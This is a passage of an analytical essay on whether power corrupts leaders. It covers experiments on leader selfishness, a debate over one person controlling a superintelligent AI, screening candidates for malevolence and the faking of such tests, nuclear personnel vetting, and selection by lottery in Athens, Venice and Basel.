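*L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

A leader starts with *L* and gains *l* from each further unit taken. The most that people consider acceptable is *n*. Each unit beyond *n* causes the leader guilt or discomfort *c*, which falls as the leader's power *p* rises. The leader goes past *n* only when *c*(*p*) is smaller than *l*. Somebody with a strong conscience starts with a large *c*, but enough power could still bring it below *l*.

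The experiment can't show that conscience weakened. With three followers, a selfish leader took 20 points from each instead of 60 from one, and many people find it easier to do a little harm to several people than a lot to one. Most of the rise in the second experiment came when the fourth option, with its much larger prize, appeared, while the rise after the extra followers arrived could have been due to chance. So the leaders' consciences may have stayed the same while the temptation grew. The researchers suggest a better test, which would give leaders more power elsewhere, keep their options for one particular follower the same, and check whether they treat that follower worse.

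The difference affects which remedy is better. If power slowly weakens a person's conscience, replacing the person helps. If it only offers temptations that most people give in to, the next person will too, so it is better to remove the tempting options.

The Bogotá experiment described earlier, in which students could steal from a charity fund, seems to suggest the opposite, since temptation mattered much less there than self-selection. But the students in Bogotá had to think of stealing for themselves, whereas the researchers in Switzerland printed the selfish choice on a list. A position with wide legal discretion is more like the Swiss game, because its holder can do a lot of harm without breaking a rule.

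### Whether power reveals character

Another view is that power brings out traits people already had. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017) collects the experiments supporting it. Power frees people from having to please others, so they act more on their own goals, whether those are selfish or kind.

Several of these experiments sorted people by character before giving them a feeling of power or a title. Van Dijk and De Cremer let Dutch students take tokens from a shared pool of 400. The experimenters would double whatever remained and split it evenly. Being named group leader made competitive and individualistic students take more but made no difference to cooperative ones. Chen and colleagues found that feeling powerful led people who keep score in their relationships to give more of the work to a partner, and led people who see themselves as helpful to take on more of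 it. DeCelles and colleagues found that power made people more generous in a money game if being fair and kind was central to how they saw themselves, and more selfish if it was not.

A study of working teams fits this pattern. PsyPost's *Teams led by powerful but psychopathic leaders perform worse, study finds* (2023) reports that having a psychopathic leader was associated with poor team performance when the leader also had a lot of power.

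Bendahan and colleagues predicted, partly because of DeCelles's results, that honesty would protect leaders from the effects of power, but it didn't. They also criticise the field's usual method of asking people to remember or imagine having power, because participants can guess what the experimenter hopes to see, and remembering power is not the same as having it. That is a fair objection to several of the experiments above, though not to the one with tokens, where the leaders could really take more.

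The evidence doesn't settle the question, because honesty is not quite the same as seeing oneself as a fair person, and 168 leaders are too few to rule out a moderate protective effect. The two views could also both be true. In the model above, character sets the initial size of *c* and power lowers it, so people with weak scruples would give in first and others later. The Swiss results do count against the idea that a decent person will stay decent however much power they get.

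### The case for secure power

Most of this research concerns small amounts of power for a short time. A debate on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, deals with the opposite extreme: one person, or a few, in control of a superintelligent AI that obeys them and that no rival can match. The pessimistic side comes from cousin_it, in *How risky would it be if powerful AI obeyed one or a few people?* The opponent in that exchange thinks that competition for power corrupts people and that secure power would improve them. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

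- Most people wish others more good than ill, including most powerful people, who are only modestly worse than average.
- Circumstances shape character. Threats and rivalry bring out the worst in people, and safety brings out the best.
- No ruler in history has been safe, because all of them could lose power, and all of them would die. Much of the suffering under dictators came from greed, or from ignorance made worse by flattery.
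- A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have nothing to fear, could get the truth by asking, and could make everyone rich at almost no personal cost. Over decades or centuries of reflection, such a ruler would probably become a better person.

The opponent puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%, and the chance that somebody truly horrible ends up in charge at 1% to 10%. If many people instead controlled AI systems able to invent new weapons, the most vicious of them might strike first. So concentrated control could be safer, and a small cooperative group would be safer than a single person. The opponent calls these guesses unreliable and would prefer that nobody build such AI until people understand it better.

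The claim about insecurity has some support. Maner and Mead told some student leaders that they could lose their position if others performed better. Those who liked to dominate then tended to exclude talented members of their group, which protected the leaders and hurt the group. Rus and colleagues (2026) studied 546 leaders and 1,718 of their subordinates, and found that leaders who feared losing power were more abusive, especially if they were Machiavellian.

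Security doesn't necessarily make people good. The leaders in the Swiss game were about as secure as an experiment can make them, since they were anonymous and nobody could punish or replace them. They also knew what everyone thought a responsible leader should do, and the ones with more power still behaved worse. Someone who thinks security improves behavior could answer that the game lasted a few minutes and that restraint cost the leaders real money, while a ruler with unlimited wealth would hardly notice the loss.

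History is a problem for that answer. Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo as his private possession from 1885 to 1908. He was already a king and too far away for anyone there to hurt him, but his agents still brutalised the population for rubber. Russian nobles held serfs for generations without choosing to free them, until the tsar did in 1861. The optimist blames both cases on greed and competition for wealth, which superintelligence would make pointless. But people who were already very rich for their time still wanted more, and some things people compete for, such as being above everyone else, can't be made abundant.

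Rulers sometimes choose to be ignorant, too. When China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in 1959, Mao dismissed him, and the famine got worse. An honest adviser is useful only to a ruler who wants to hear bad news, and one who doesn't could order an obedient AI to keep quiet.

cousin_it's objection concerns the ruler's moral growth. Most people in that position, cousin_it thinks, would never think of asking the AI to help them develop morally. cousin_it reads the optimistic argument as assuming a constant small chance, each day, that the ruler makes the request. If that chance were one in 10,000, the ruler would have a 97% chance of asking within a century. But if the daily chance halved every year as the ruler settled into comfortable habits, the chance of ever asking would be only about 7%. Almost everything therefore depends on whether rulers stay curious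 about their own faults, and there is no evidence about how people behave after a century of absolute power.

The ruler would also have to win power first, and the optimist says competition makes people worse. Whoever gained secure power would have just come through the fiercest contest, and would decide at that point what the AI protects, whom it obeys and whether anyone can take it away from them. A 1% to 10% chance that the ruler is a horrible person is also much worse here than in an ordinary government, because nobody could remove that person later. The warning about many rivals with powerful weapons is a separate argument, and it would still have force even if secure power made nobody better.

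### Claims about AI executives

Michael Watkins, a professor at the business school IMD, argued in November 2023 that dark traits matter more in AI than in other industries. He was writing in the week when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him. *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"* (IMD, 2023) accepts that overconfidence, narcissism and Machiavellianism can help an ordinary technology company. A narcissistic chief executive may attract talent and investors, and an overconfident one may pursue an idea others would drop. If things go wrong, the company and its backers bear most of the losses. Watkins thinks AI could be as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction, in which case everyone else would bear them.

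The argument about who bears the losses is sound if AI is that dangerous, whether dark traits are common or rare among AI executives. It doesn't show that they are common, and Watkins didn't measure these traits in anyone. He printed a questionnaire to illustrate how the military assesses people who handle such weapons, and he said it was not a real test.

His evidence about an actual executive is an anecdote from a magazine profile, in which Altman described keeping guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks in case of a disaster such as a synthetic virus. He takes this as a reason to question Altman's fitness to make decisions about AI. Altman added in the same passage that he tried not to think about it too much. Preparing for disasters is not a sign of narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy, and it could equally suggest that someone takes large risks seriously.

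The general research gives some reason to expect more narcissism among people who founded or won control of large companies than among the public. It is much weaker evidence about any one of them. In the earlier example, where one person in a thousand wins and very narcissistic people are three times as common among the winners, 93% of the winners are still not very narcissistic.

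## Screening candidates for dangerous traits

The most direct way to deal with dangerous candidates is to identify and reject them. In 2020, Althaus and Baumann proposed that psychologists develop measures of malevolence that a clever person can't game. Althaus and Baumann define malevolence as high levels of the dark triad traits or of sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering. Organisations would use the measures when choosing heads of government, chief executives and anyone whose judgement will shape very powerful AI.

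They compare such a test to a security clearance. Applicants for top-secret clearance in the United States let investigators question their former spouses, colleagues and neighbours and read their psychiatric records, which few people would tolerate for an ordinary job. Part of the benefit would come from everyone knowing the result. Many people suspected early on that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were malevolent, but saying so was dangerous, and others could dismiss the accusation as slander. A test result that all sides trusted would have been harder to dismiss.

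Nobody has built such a measure yet, according to *What is malevolence?*, which Althaus later wrote with two colleagues. *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests starting with imperfect tests anyway, trying them in small organisations before frontier AI companies, and using scores as one piece of information before setting a pass mark. The essay assumes that noisy screening is probably better than none, but that depends on how noisy it is and how much harm comes from rejecting suitable candidates.

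### The people standard tests miss

The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, one of the most common measures of psychopathy, has 20 items in two groups. One group covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt. The other covers impulsiveness, angry reactions and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think somebody with only the first group of traits is probably more dangerous than somebody with both. Impulsive people get into trouble early, whereas a patient person stays out of prison, never sees a therapist, and has years to build a reputation for kindness. Psychologists know least about these patient people, whom a board would most want to keep out, because much of the research on psychopaths uses prisoners.

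Estimates of how many people are dangerous also depend on the measure used. *What is malevolence?* cites a pooled analysis that put psychopathy at 4.5% of adults across all instruments, but at only 1.2% on the Psychopathy Checklist. Critics say the checklist gives too much weight to criminal behaviour.

Althaus and his colleagues suggest a broader target, the tendency to place negative value or no value on other people's well-being. People with this tendency include those who have no wish to hurt anyone but don't mind if others get hurt. In a survey of more than 37,000 people, about 12% disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable.

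Sincere ideals don't rule out malevolence. Stalin repeatedly risked prison and his life for communism. Narcissists may honestly believe they alone can save the world, so even a perfect lie detector wouldn't flag that claim.

### Personality questionnaires

Questionnaires work tolerably well when the answers are anonymous and nothing depends on them. A job offer changes the answers.

*Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) pooled studies that tested the same people under different conditions. When selection depended on the result, people scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on extraversion, according to ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026). A rise of 0.59 takes an average person to about the 72nd percentile. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant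 Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) compared applicants with non-applicants in 33 studies and found a gap of 0.45 for conscientiousness but only 0.11 for extraversion. The pattern was different for jobs such as sales, which suggests that applicants fit their answers to the job.

*Do applicants fake?* asked people who had applied for a job to retake the same test honestly, and found that a significant number had faked the first time. Interviews don't solve the problem, because most applicants fake at least a little in those too, according to *A review of applicant faking in selection interviews* (Melchers, Roulin and Buehl, 2020).

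Loy, Christiansen and colleagues found in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings* that personality tests were consistently less predictive when a job was at stake. The ranking of candidates would stay the same if everyone inflated their scores equally, but manipulative people are more willing to lie, so the problem is probably worse for dark traits. An honest candidate who admits to occasional spite could look more dangerous than a practised liar.

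William McAuliffe, whose doctoral research was on this problem, replied to *Reasons for optimism* that measures which are harder to game are also much noisier, so the gameable ones tend to predict an individual's behavior better, despite their bias. Clare Harris, a co-author of *What is malevolence?*, answered that an expensive test could still be worth using for a few very powerful jobs. She suggested possibilities such as measuring brain activity, pupil size or the startle reflex while a person looks at upsetting images. One study she listed measured the pupils of children aged 4 to 7 to predict later conduct problems, which is very different from assessing a chief executive. Althaus and Baumann add that researchers would probably have to calibrate brain tests on diagnosed psychopaths, who are not typical of those who escape diagnosis.

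### Integrity tests

Employers have long used integrity tests to predict theft, absence and other misconduct. Some tests use direct questions about past offences and attitudes to stealing, and others use less obvious questions about personality.

Estimates of how well integrity tests work have changed a lot. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993) pooled 665 results and reached a very favourable conclusion. Critics complained that much of the evidence came from companies that sold the tests. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, therefore pooled 104 studies that met professional standards. They found a correlation with job performance of 0.27 in the test publishers' studies and 0.12 in other studies. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*,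 argued that earlier analysts had over-corrected for the narrow range of people in their samples, and put the figure between the 1993 and 2012 estimates.

| Analysis | What the test score predicted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* | Supervisors' ratings of performance | 0.41 |
| Van Iddekinge and colleagues | Job performance | 0.15 |
| | Misconduct, all measures | 0.32 |
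| | Misconduct that employees admitted | 0.42 |
| | Misconduct that other people reported | 0.11 |
| | Misconduct in employers' records | 0.15 |
| Sackett and colleagues | Job performance | 0.31 |

The drop from 0.42 to 0.11 or 0.15 is worrying. People who admit to bad behaviour on a test will also admit to it in a survey, so the higher figure may partly reflect candour. The lower figures are also flawed, because colleagues and records miss a lot of misconduct. Results also vary widely between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the correlation with performance would be below 0.05 in about a tenth of them.

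Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions, predict performance better (0.42). But none of these studies measured what people do with great power.

### Former colleagues and background checks

People who have worked with a candidate have seen behavior that questionnaires don't cover. Althaus and Baumann think colleagues' ratings are harder to manipulate than self-reports, though a malevolent person may have charmed the raters or may bribe them to lie. One commenter on *Reasons for optimism* argued that many such people can't stay undiscovered for long and have to keep changing their social circles, so ratings would catch at least them. Harris agreed that this could work for people who don't yet have power. Raters will keep quiet if they think a candidate can work out who complained and punish them. She also worried that a narcissist's devoted followers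 would drown out the critics.

A glowing reference from a former boss is weak evidence of a candidate's character, because managers who like to dominate seem to find subordinates with dark traits useful. The best witnesses are probably people who once worked under the candidate and no longer depend on them.

Impressions from meetings are less reliable. Althaus and Baumann quote Churchill, who said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler but made the same mistake himself when he added, "I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin."

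A background investigation looks for crimes, debts, lies on the application form and similar warning signs. It is useful because most of this conduct took place before the candidate knew about the job. But it does little against a patient person with a clean record. Investigators can also miss things, and Harris mentions a paper claiming that they overlooked warning signs about Edward Snowden, the intelligence contractor who leaked secret documents in 2013. Many people regard Snowden as a public-spirited whistleblower, though, and screening out people like him could be a problem too. Clearance investigators look for disloyalty, so an AI company that copied them might reject the employees who would report a dangerous chief executive.

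Some police forces run covert tests, which are hard to game because the officer doesn't know that the situation is staged. But nobody can stage a situation in which a candidate seems to control the world's most capable AI.

### Continuous vetting

All the tools so far assess people before they have power, so they can't detect whether power later corrupts them. The US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons, also monitors them after they join. Candidates undergo a background investigation, a review of their medical and personnel records, and an interview with a responsible officer. After they join, supervisors, medical staff and colleagues must report signs of unreliability, such as heavy drinking or money trouble, and members must report their own problems. The officer can immediately suspend anyone from nuclear duty. The military treats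 suspension as a precaution rather than a punishment, which should make it easier to report a friend.

This kind of screening works well for problems that show in daily life, such as drinking, drug use and mental distress, but less well for finding something a whole group is hiding. In 2014 the Air Force announced that dozens of missile launch officers at Malmstrom base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. It discovered the cheating through a drug investigation.

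The programme also doesn't screen the president, who can order a nuclear launch. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

An AI company could vet the engineers with access to its model weights in much the same way. To vet its chief executive, it would need someone who has the authority to suspend the chief executive and is not afraid to do so.

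### What an imperfect test can achieve

Suppose that 5% of candidates are dangerous, which is close to the 4.5% estimate for psychopathy, and that a test is right 80% of the time about both dangerous and harmless people. For 1,000 candidates, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

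Only 17% of the people flagged are dangerous, because harmless people are so much more numerous that even a modest error rate produces many false alarms. But the share of dangerous people among those who pass falls from 5% to about 1.3%. In general, if *p* is the dangerous share of candidates and *a* is the test's accuracy, the dangerous share of those flagged is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

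If only 1.2% of candidates were dangerous, as on the psychopathy checklist, fewer than 5% of those flagged would be.

Rejecting everyone the test flags would exclude 190 harmless people and 40 dangerous ones, or nearly five harmless people for each dangerous one. This is worthwhile if appointing a dangerous person would do at least five times as much harm as passing over a harmless one. That is likely for the top position at a frontier AI company, where a bad appointment could be impossible to reverse and the next candidate is probably nearly as good, but unlikely for a junior programming job. A flagged person has only a 17% chance of being dangerous, which is far too low to justify calling anyone dangerous in public.

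Using the test to decide whom to investigate would reject fewer good candidates. If a second check were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 32 dangerous people and 38 harmless ones would fail both. Rejecting only those 70 would still reduce the dangerous share of the remaining candidates to 1.9%. In practice, the two checks would make some of the same mistakes, because someone who can charm an interviewer can often charm a referee.

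No existing tool is close to 80% accuracy, though. If dangerousness and test scores follow bell curves, a test that accurate would need to correlate with dangerousness at nearly 0.7. If an organisation instead used a test with a correlation of 0.32, the overall figure for integrity tests and misconduct, and rejected the worst-scoring fifth of candidates, the share of dangerous people among the remaining candidates would fall only from 5% to 3.6%. With a correlation of 0.15, it would fall to 4.4%, and the organisation would still have rejected about a fifth of the harmless candidates.

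Faking has a similar effect. If half the dangerous candidates could always fool the 80% test, 3.8% of those who passed would be dangerous, and most of the dangerous people who passed would be the best liars.

### Voters and pretenders

In *Choosing a Public-Spirited Leader*, Markussen and Tyran (2017) tested whether voters can screen candidates by watching their behavior. At the University of Copenhagen, 234 economics students played a game in groups of three. Each started with 20 points and could keep them or put them in a common pot, which returned half of its total to every member. Giving a point therefore left the giver half a point worse off and each of the other two half a point better off.

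After five rounds, the students learned that there would be one more, and that other players would probably see their contributions in that round and then vote for a leader. The leader would control all 60 of a group's points and could keep them or put them in the pot, which would give everyone 30. Every student committed to a choice as leader before learning who had won, so the researchers could compare winners with losers.

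As leaders, 42% of students would have kept everything and 18% would have shared everything, so the choice of leader mattered a lot. The voters chose sensibly, since 74% of winners in the main version of the experiment had given the most in their group or tied for the most. But the winners were no more generous as leaders than the losers, and not significantly more generous than leaders picked at random.

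The main reason seems to be that selfish students pretended to be generous. Across the experiment, 26 students gave all their points in the visible round and then chose to keep everything as leader. Fifteen of them were in the main version, and nine of those won, compared with the five expected by chance. Students who pretended did about as well as openly selfish ones, because their extra wins made up for the points they gave away.

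Markussen and Tyran's model estimates how much worse voters choose when candidates can pretend to be public-spirited. If 18% of people are public-spirited, a random choice produces a public-spirited leader 18% of the time. Voters would choose one 45% of the time if they could see everyone's true character, but only about 20% of the time if they could see only candidates' public behavior. Far fewer students pretended in the experiment than the model predicts, so its figures are only a rough guide.

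Students' behaviour in the first five rounds, before they knew about any election, was a better guide. If each group had chosen the member who was most generous in those rounds, the leaders would have given 15 percentage points more of the money than the others. An organisation can likewise look at how candidates behaved before they had any reason to impress it.

The experiment may be too pessimistic about real elections. Candidates had to pretend for only one round, whereas a politician or executive may have to keep pretending for years. Nobody faced re-election, and with 126 students in the main version, a modest benefit from voting could have gone undetected. Markussen and Tyran also cite an experiment by Corazzini and colleagues in which candidates could make promises and elected leaders behaved better than randomly chosen ones.

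### Feigned reluctance and giving up power

Plato's preference for reluctant rulers has the same weakness, because once an organisation rewards reluctance, ambitious people will perform it. They lose nothing by declining an office that is sure to be offered again. In 220 Cao Pi, who already controlled the Chinese court, declined the emperor's throne several times before accepting it. Ivan the Terrible left Moscow in 1564 and announced that he was abdicating. When the city's alarmed residents begged him to return, he agreed on condition that he could punish traitors as he liked.

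A gesture is good evidence of character only if a dangerous person would lose too much by copying it. In the Copenhagen game, giving away all 20 points left a student 10 points worse off, while winning could bring 60, so a student could come out ahead by faking generosity.

Some people concerned about AI propose judging AI leaders by whether they have given up power they could have kept. The usual example is George Washington, who resigned command of the army in 1783 and left the presidency in 1797, although he could probably have won again. Giving up power is better evidence than a speech, because an ambitious person would have to sacrifice what they wanted. But it only counts if the leader could have kept the power, cannot take it back at will, and gets nothing better in return. Augustus fails the last condition. In 27 BC he ceremonially returned his powers to the Roman Senate, which promptly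 gave him the provinces where most of the army was stationed.

Voluntarily giving up real power is evidence of only one virtue. Sulla made himself dictator of Rome and had a great many of his opponents killed before he retired voluntarily. Few candidates have such a record, since most have never had much power to give up. If it became the accepted test, ambitious people would seek minor positions so that they could resign from them and pass.

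A better screening test would ask candidates to give up some power when they are appointed. For example, the founder of an AI company could give an independent body an irrevocable right to dismiss them. The founder might still be pretending to be modest, but that would matter less because the body could dismiss them anyway.

### Who runs the test, and what the law allows

Althaus and Baumann warn that governments could falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths. The Soviet Union did something similar when its psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and confined them to hospitals. In a company, a chief executive who chose the tester could use the results against a rival. Even an honest test would be open to abuse. Most of the people it flags are harmless, so whoever decides which candidates take it, or which scores leak, can do a lot of damage. Conversely, a board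 may ignore a bad result because it wants a leader whose ruthlessness benefits the company.

Some rules would reduce these risks. Everyone who wants the position should face the same test, with a pass mark set before anybody sees the names. Neither the candidates nor the current leader should appoint the tester, and people who fail should be able to see the evidence and respond to it. Screening by outsiders has precedents. Ancient Athens examined its officials before they took office, and state auditors screen applicants for California's redistricting commission.

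In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from requiring a medical examination before making a conditional job offer. After the offer, they may require one only if everybody entering the same kind of job must take it. A questionnaire about honesty or habits doesn't normally count as medical, but a test designed to reveal a mental disorder does. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled against the retailer Rent-A-Center for using questions from a clinical personality test to decide on promotions. A brain scan or a test for narcissistic personality disorder would probably be medical too. Another federal law stops most private employers from using lie detectors, though it exempts government agencies. European data protection law restricts the use of health data, and an applicant's consent may not count if refusing would rule them out for the job.

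These laws leave much more room to investigate candidates' past behavior, which is also harder to fake. But they deal with hiring, and the most powerful people are often not hired by anyone. A founder who controls a company never has to apply for the job, so no one can insist on a test.

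## Choosing office-holders by lottery

Screening works only if the examiners can recognize candidates' real motives and have no stake in the result. Sortition, or choosing by lottery, doesn't need examiners, and charm and campaigning can't improve anyone's chances in a fair draw. But a lottery doesn't select for ability, so most governments that relied on lotteries combined them with votes, tests or audits.

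### Athens

Athens filled most of its offices by lot for much of the fifth and fourth centuries BC. *The Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school, describes how each of the city's ten tribes chose 50 men by lot for the Council of 500, which prepared business for the meetings where all citizens could vote. Members had to be at least 30, served for one year, and could serve only twice in their lives.

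The outgoing council examined the new members before they took office. Athens also drew its archons, the senior magistrates, by lot, and examiners asked them whether they treated their parents well, paid their taxes and had done their military service. Any citizen could object to a candidate. When a magistrate's year ended, auditors went through his accounts, and citizens then had three days to lodge complaints. The Athenians elected their ten generals, and could re-elect them as often as they liked, presumably because an incompetent general could lose a war.

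Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that choosing officials by lot is democratic and electing them is oligarchic. He also mentions Heraea, a Greek city that switched from elections to lots because the people who canvassed for votes kept winning. His explanation is an early version of the contest hypothesis. The obvious objection, that a lottery ignores skill, is just as old. According to Xenophon, the accusers of Socrates said he had mocked the lot because nobody would choose a ship's pilot or a builder that way.

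There is little evidence that the system prevented abuse. The system lasted for well over a century, with two short interruptions. Thucydides reports that when oligarchs seized power in 411 BC, they paid the council members and sent them home, so they must have thought the council was an obstacle. But the draw, the examination, the audit and the one-year term operated together, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

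Athens also drew from volunteers, but the size of its council reduced the problem of self-selection, because a few ambitious men could not have filled it. Over 30 years the council had 15,000 places to fill, and nobody could serve more than twice, so at least 7,500 different men had to serve, out of perhaps 30,000 citizens at any one time.

### Venice

From 1268 to 1797, Venice chose its head of state, the Doge, by alternating draws and votes among the aristocrats of its Great Council. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, set out the ten rounds:

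| Round | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 members of the Great Council |
| 2 | Lot | 9 of the 30 |
| 3 | Vote | 40 people, each approved by at least 7 of the 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 of the 40 |
| 5 | Vote | 25 people, each approved by at least 9 of the 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 of the 25 |
| 7 | Vote | 45 people, each approved by at least 7 of the 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 of the 45 |
| 9 | Vote | 41 people, each approved by at least 9 of the 11 |
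| 10 | Vote | The Doge, approved by at least 25 of the 41 |

When Venice chose its Doge, no two members of a family could sit in the same group of electors. Molinari (2020) thinks the aim was to stop a family or clique from installing its own candidate and taking permanent control (*How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*). A briber couldn't know in advance who the final 41 electors would be.

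The procedure made it harder for a candidate to guarantee victory by buying votes in the whole council, but it gave him a chance even if he bought fewer than half. By Mowbray and Gollmann's formula, a candidate who had bought 60% of a large electorate would have had about a 67% chance of winning, whereas under majority voting he would have been certain to win. With 40%, he would have had a 33% chance instead of none. The procedure also gave minorities some bargaining power. In a council of 480 split into two factions, a minority of 138 would more often than not have forced the majority to negotiate at some stage.

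A small group of families kept control, though no single family took it permanently. The 75 Doges chosen this way had only 44 surnames between them, and 70 of the Doges came from families that already had seats in the Great Council in 1297. The lots also didn't prevent manoeuvring in the final vote. In 1423 Francesco Foscari went from 17 votes in one ballot to 26 in the next, allegedly because his supporters had been pretending to back a candidate nobody wanted. He then ruled for 34 years, longer than any other Doge.

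Venice was stable for centuries, while Genoa, which adopted partly random methods much later, suffered repeated civil wars between its clans. Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, in *How to prevent leadership hubris* (2020), take this contrast as evidence for choosing leaders by lottery. This is weak evidence because the two cities differed in many other ways. Venice also had another protection. A position with few powers is safer whoever holds it, and the Doge had "much magnificence, but little real power", according to the introduction to an early account of a Doge's election published by Fordham University.

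### Basel

In seventeenth-century Basel, a few families held most of the seats on the city's councils and most of the university's chairs. Around 1666, reportedly only one professor was not related to all the others (Füssel, 2010, *Präzedenzen, Promotionen und Patrone*). In 1688 the city began to exclude a third of the voters by lot before each election so that nobody could be sure which votes were worth buying, but often this just made corruption more expensive.

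In 1718 Basel therefore left the final choice to chance. Candidates for a professorship first had to prove their qualifications. If two or three were eligible, a draw decided between them. If there were more, the professors split by lot into three groups, each group chose one candidate by secret vote, and a draw decided among the three. Berger and colleagues call this partly random selection, meaning a lottery among candidates who have first passed a test of competence. Council elections worked similarly, with three finalists at first and six from 1740.

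The best historical evidence on lotteries comes from these councils. Geweke and Rost (2025), in *Lottery-Based Elections, Power Monopolization, and Urban Development*, compared Basel with Zurich, a similar city that had considered lotteries and rejected them. They traced 1,202 politicians between 1666 and 1794 and measured how far a few families dominated each council, using the index

10,000 × (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … )

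where each *s* is one family's share of the seats. If 13 families each hold one of 13 seats, the index is 769. If one family holds three and ten others hold one each, it is 1,124.

After 1718 the index fell in Basel relative to Zurich and stayed lower. Merchants gained seats on Basel's most powerful council, while rentiers, who lived on investments and property, lost them. Trade and trade tax revenue grew faster in Basel than in Zurich. Peter Ochs, a Basel politician of the 1790s, called the lottery "a dam against obvious bribery".

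The comparison between Basel and Zurich has weaknesses. Basel adopted the lottery after an uprising and with the support of its clergy, not by chance. In Zurich, reforms after an uprising in 1713 barred members of the second most powerful council from actively running a trading business, which probably explains part of the difference in merchants between the cities. The lottery also opened the councils only to a wider elite, and craftsmen were no more likely than before to reach the top.

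The prospect of a draw seems to change who applies. Geweke and Rost also found that fewer men in Basel pursued careers in government once a draw could ruin their chances, so a lottery may deter careerists as well as stop them from winning. The blog Equality by Lot (2020) quotes a Swiss study in which a draw among the top three candidates led more high-performing women to apply for top jobs, without lowering the candidates' performance.

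It is harder to say whether the lottery helped the university. Füssel thinks that procedures of this kind did little to weaken the families, and that change came when Basel began to recruit professors from abroad. But he is describing the rules of 1688, under which voters still made the final choice. The university declined during the eighteenth century, though the University of Basel's *Endless discussions about reform* doesn't attribute this to the lottery. At the time, the Senate complained about low salaries and a lack of support from the city.

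According to the biographical article *Bernoulli Daniel*, Daniel Bernoulli, one of the great scientists of the century, lost the draw for the chair of anatomy and botany in 1721 and also missed the chair of logic through bad luck. *Daniel Bernoulli's Research in Basel* (2023) recounts that he did not get a chair in Basel until 1733. Passing over such an able scientist looks like an obvious drawback of the lottery, but Bernoulli was also the son of a Basel professor from one of the dominant families, and the reform was meant to make it harder for such men to inherit chairs.

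### An experiment on lotteries and overconfidence

Berger and colleagues tested Basel's method on 864 students in Zurich. They studied hubris, which they define as the abuse of power by overconfident people. They reasoned that winning a competition confirms overconfident people's belief in their own superiority, while being chosen by lottery reminds them that they were lucky.

The students worked in 144 groups of six and answered 30 general-knowledge questions. In a third of the groups, the highest scorer became the leader. In another third, the researchers picked the leader at random from all six members, and in the rest, from the three highest scorers. Students knew which method applied to their group. They also estimated their own scores, and the researchers counted anyone who guessed too high as overconfident.

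Each leader then divided real money, with a unit worth about $0.11:

| Choice | Leader receives | Each of the five followers receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 210 | 210 |
| Standard | 220 | 190 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 |
| Very selfish | 370 | 10 |

In about nine out of ten groups, the most common view beforehand was that the leader should choose the equal split. The researchers counted the last two choices as abuse of power.

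| | Best score | Lottery among all six | Lottery among top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' average quiz score | 15.5 | 11.8 | 12.1 |
| Estimated rate of abuse, overconfident leaders | 42% | 32% | 10% |
| Actual abuse, overconfident leaders | 11 of 28 | 6 of 17 | 3 of 25 |
| Estimated rate of abuse, underconfident leaders | 15% | 27% | 55% |
| Actual abuse, all other leaders | 4 of 20 | 8 of 31 | 10 of 23 |
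| Actual abuse, all leaders | 15 of 48 | 14 of 48 | 13 of 48 |

The estimated rates are for leaders whose confidence was one standard deviation above or below average. The last row shows practically no difference between the methods, so the lottery among the top three changed which leaders abused their power but not how many did. Berger and colleagues emphasise that overconfident leaders behaved much better under this lottery than under competition. They mention in a footnote that underconfident leaders behaved much worse under it, and leave this for later research because their theory concerns only overconfident people.

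Whether partly random selection helps would therefore depend on who gets the job. If the raw rates in the table held elsewhere, the method would reduce abuse only where more than about 46% of leaders were overconfident. If 80% were, abuse would fall from 35% to 18%. Berger and colleagues expect it to work better on real executives than on students, because executives are more narcissistic. That's plausible, but these rates come from groups of 20 to 28 people, and nobody has tried the experiment on executives.

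### Competence lost and abuse avoided

Berger and colleagues also model the trade-off between competence and abuse. A share *p* of candidates is competent, and a test judges competence correctly with probability *q*. Winning outright brings out bad behaviour in some leaders, and a share *t* still behaves well. The expected value of choosing by competition is

*qp*[*tH*ᴳ + (1 − *t*)*H*ᴮ] + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)[*tL*ᴳ + (1 − *t*)*L*ᴮ] − *s*

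Adding a draw to the competition for leadership removes the trigger for bad behaviour but raises the chance of getting an incompetent leader, by an amount that depends on a number *r*. Berger and colleagues conclude that competition beats a pure lottery if the test of candidates is cheap and accurate enough, but that a well-designed draw among the best candidates always beats competition. In one of their examples, where 30% of managers are selfish and the test is right 60% of the time, the draw is better as long as *r* is below 0.35.

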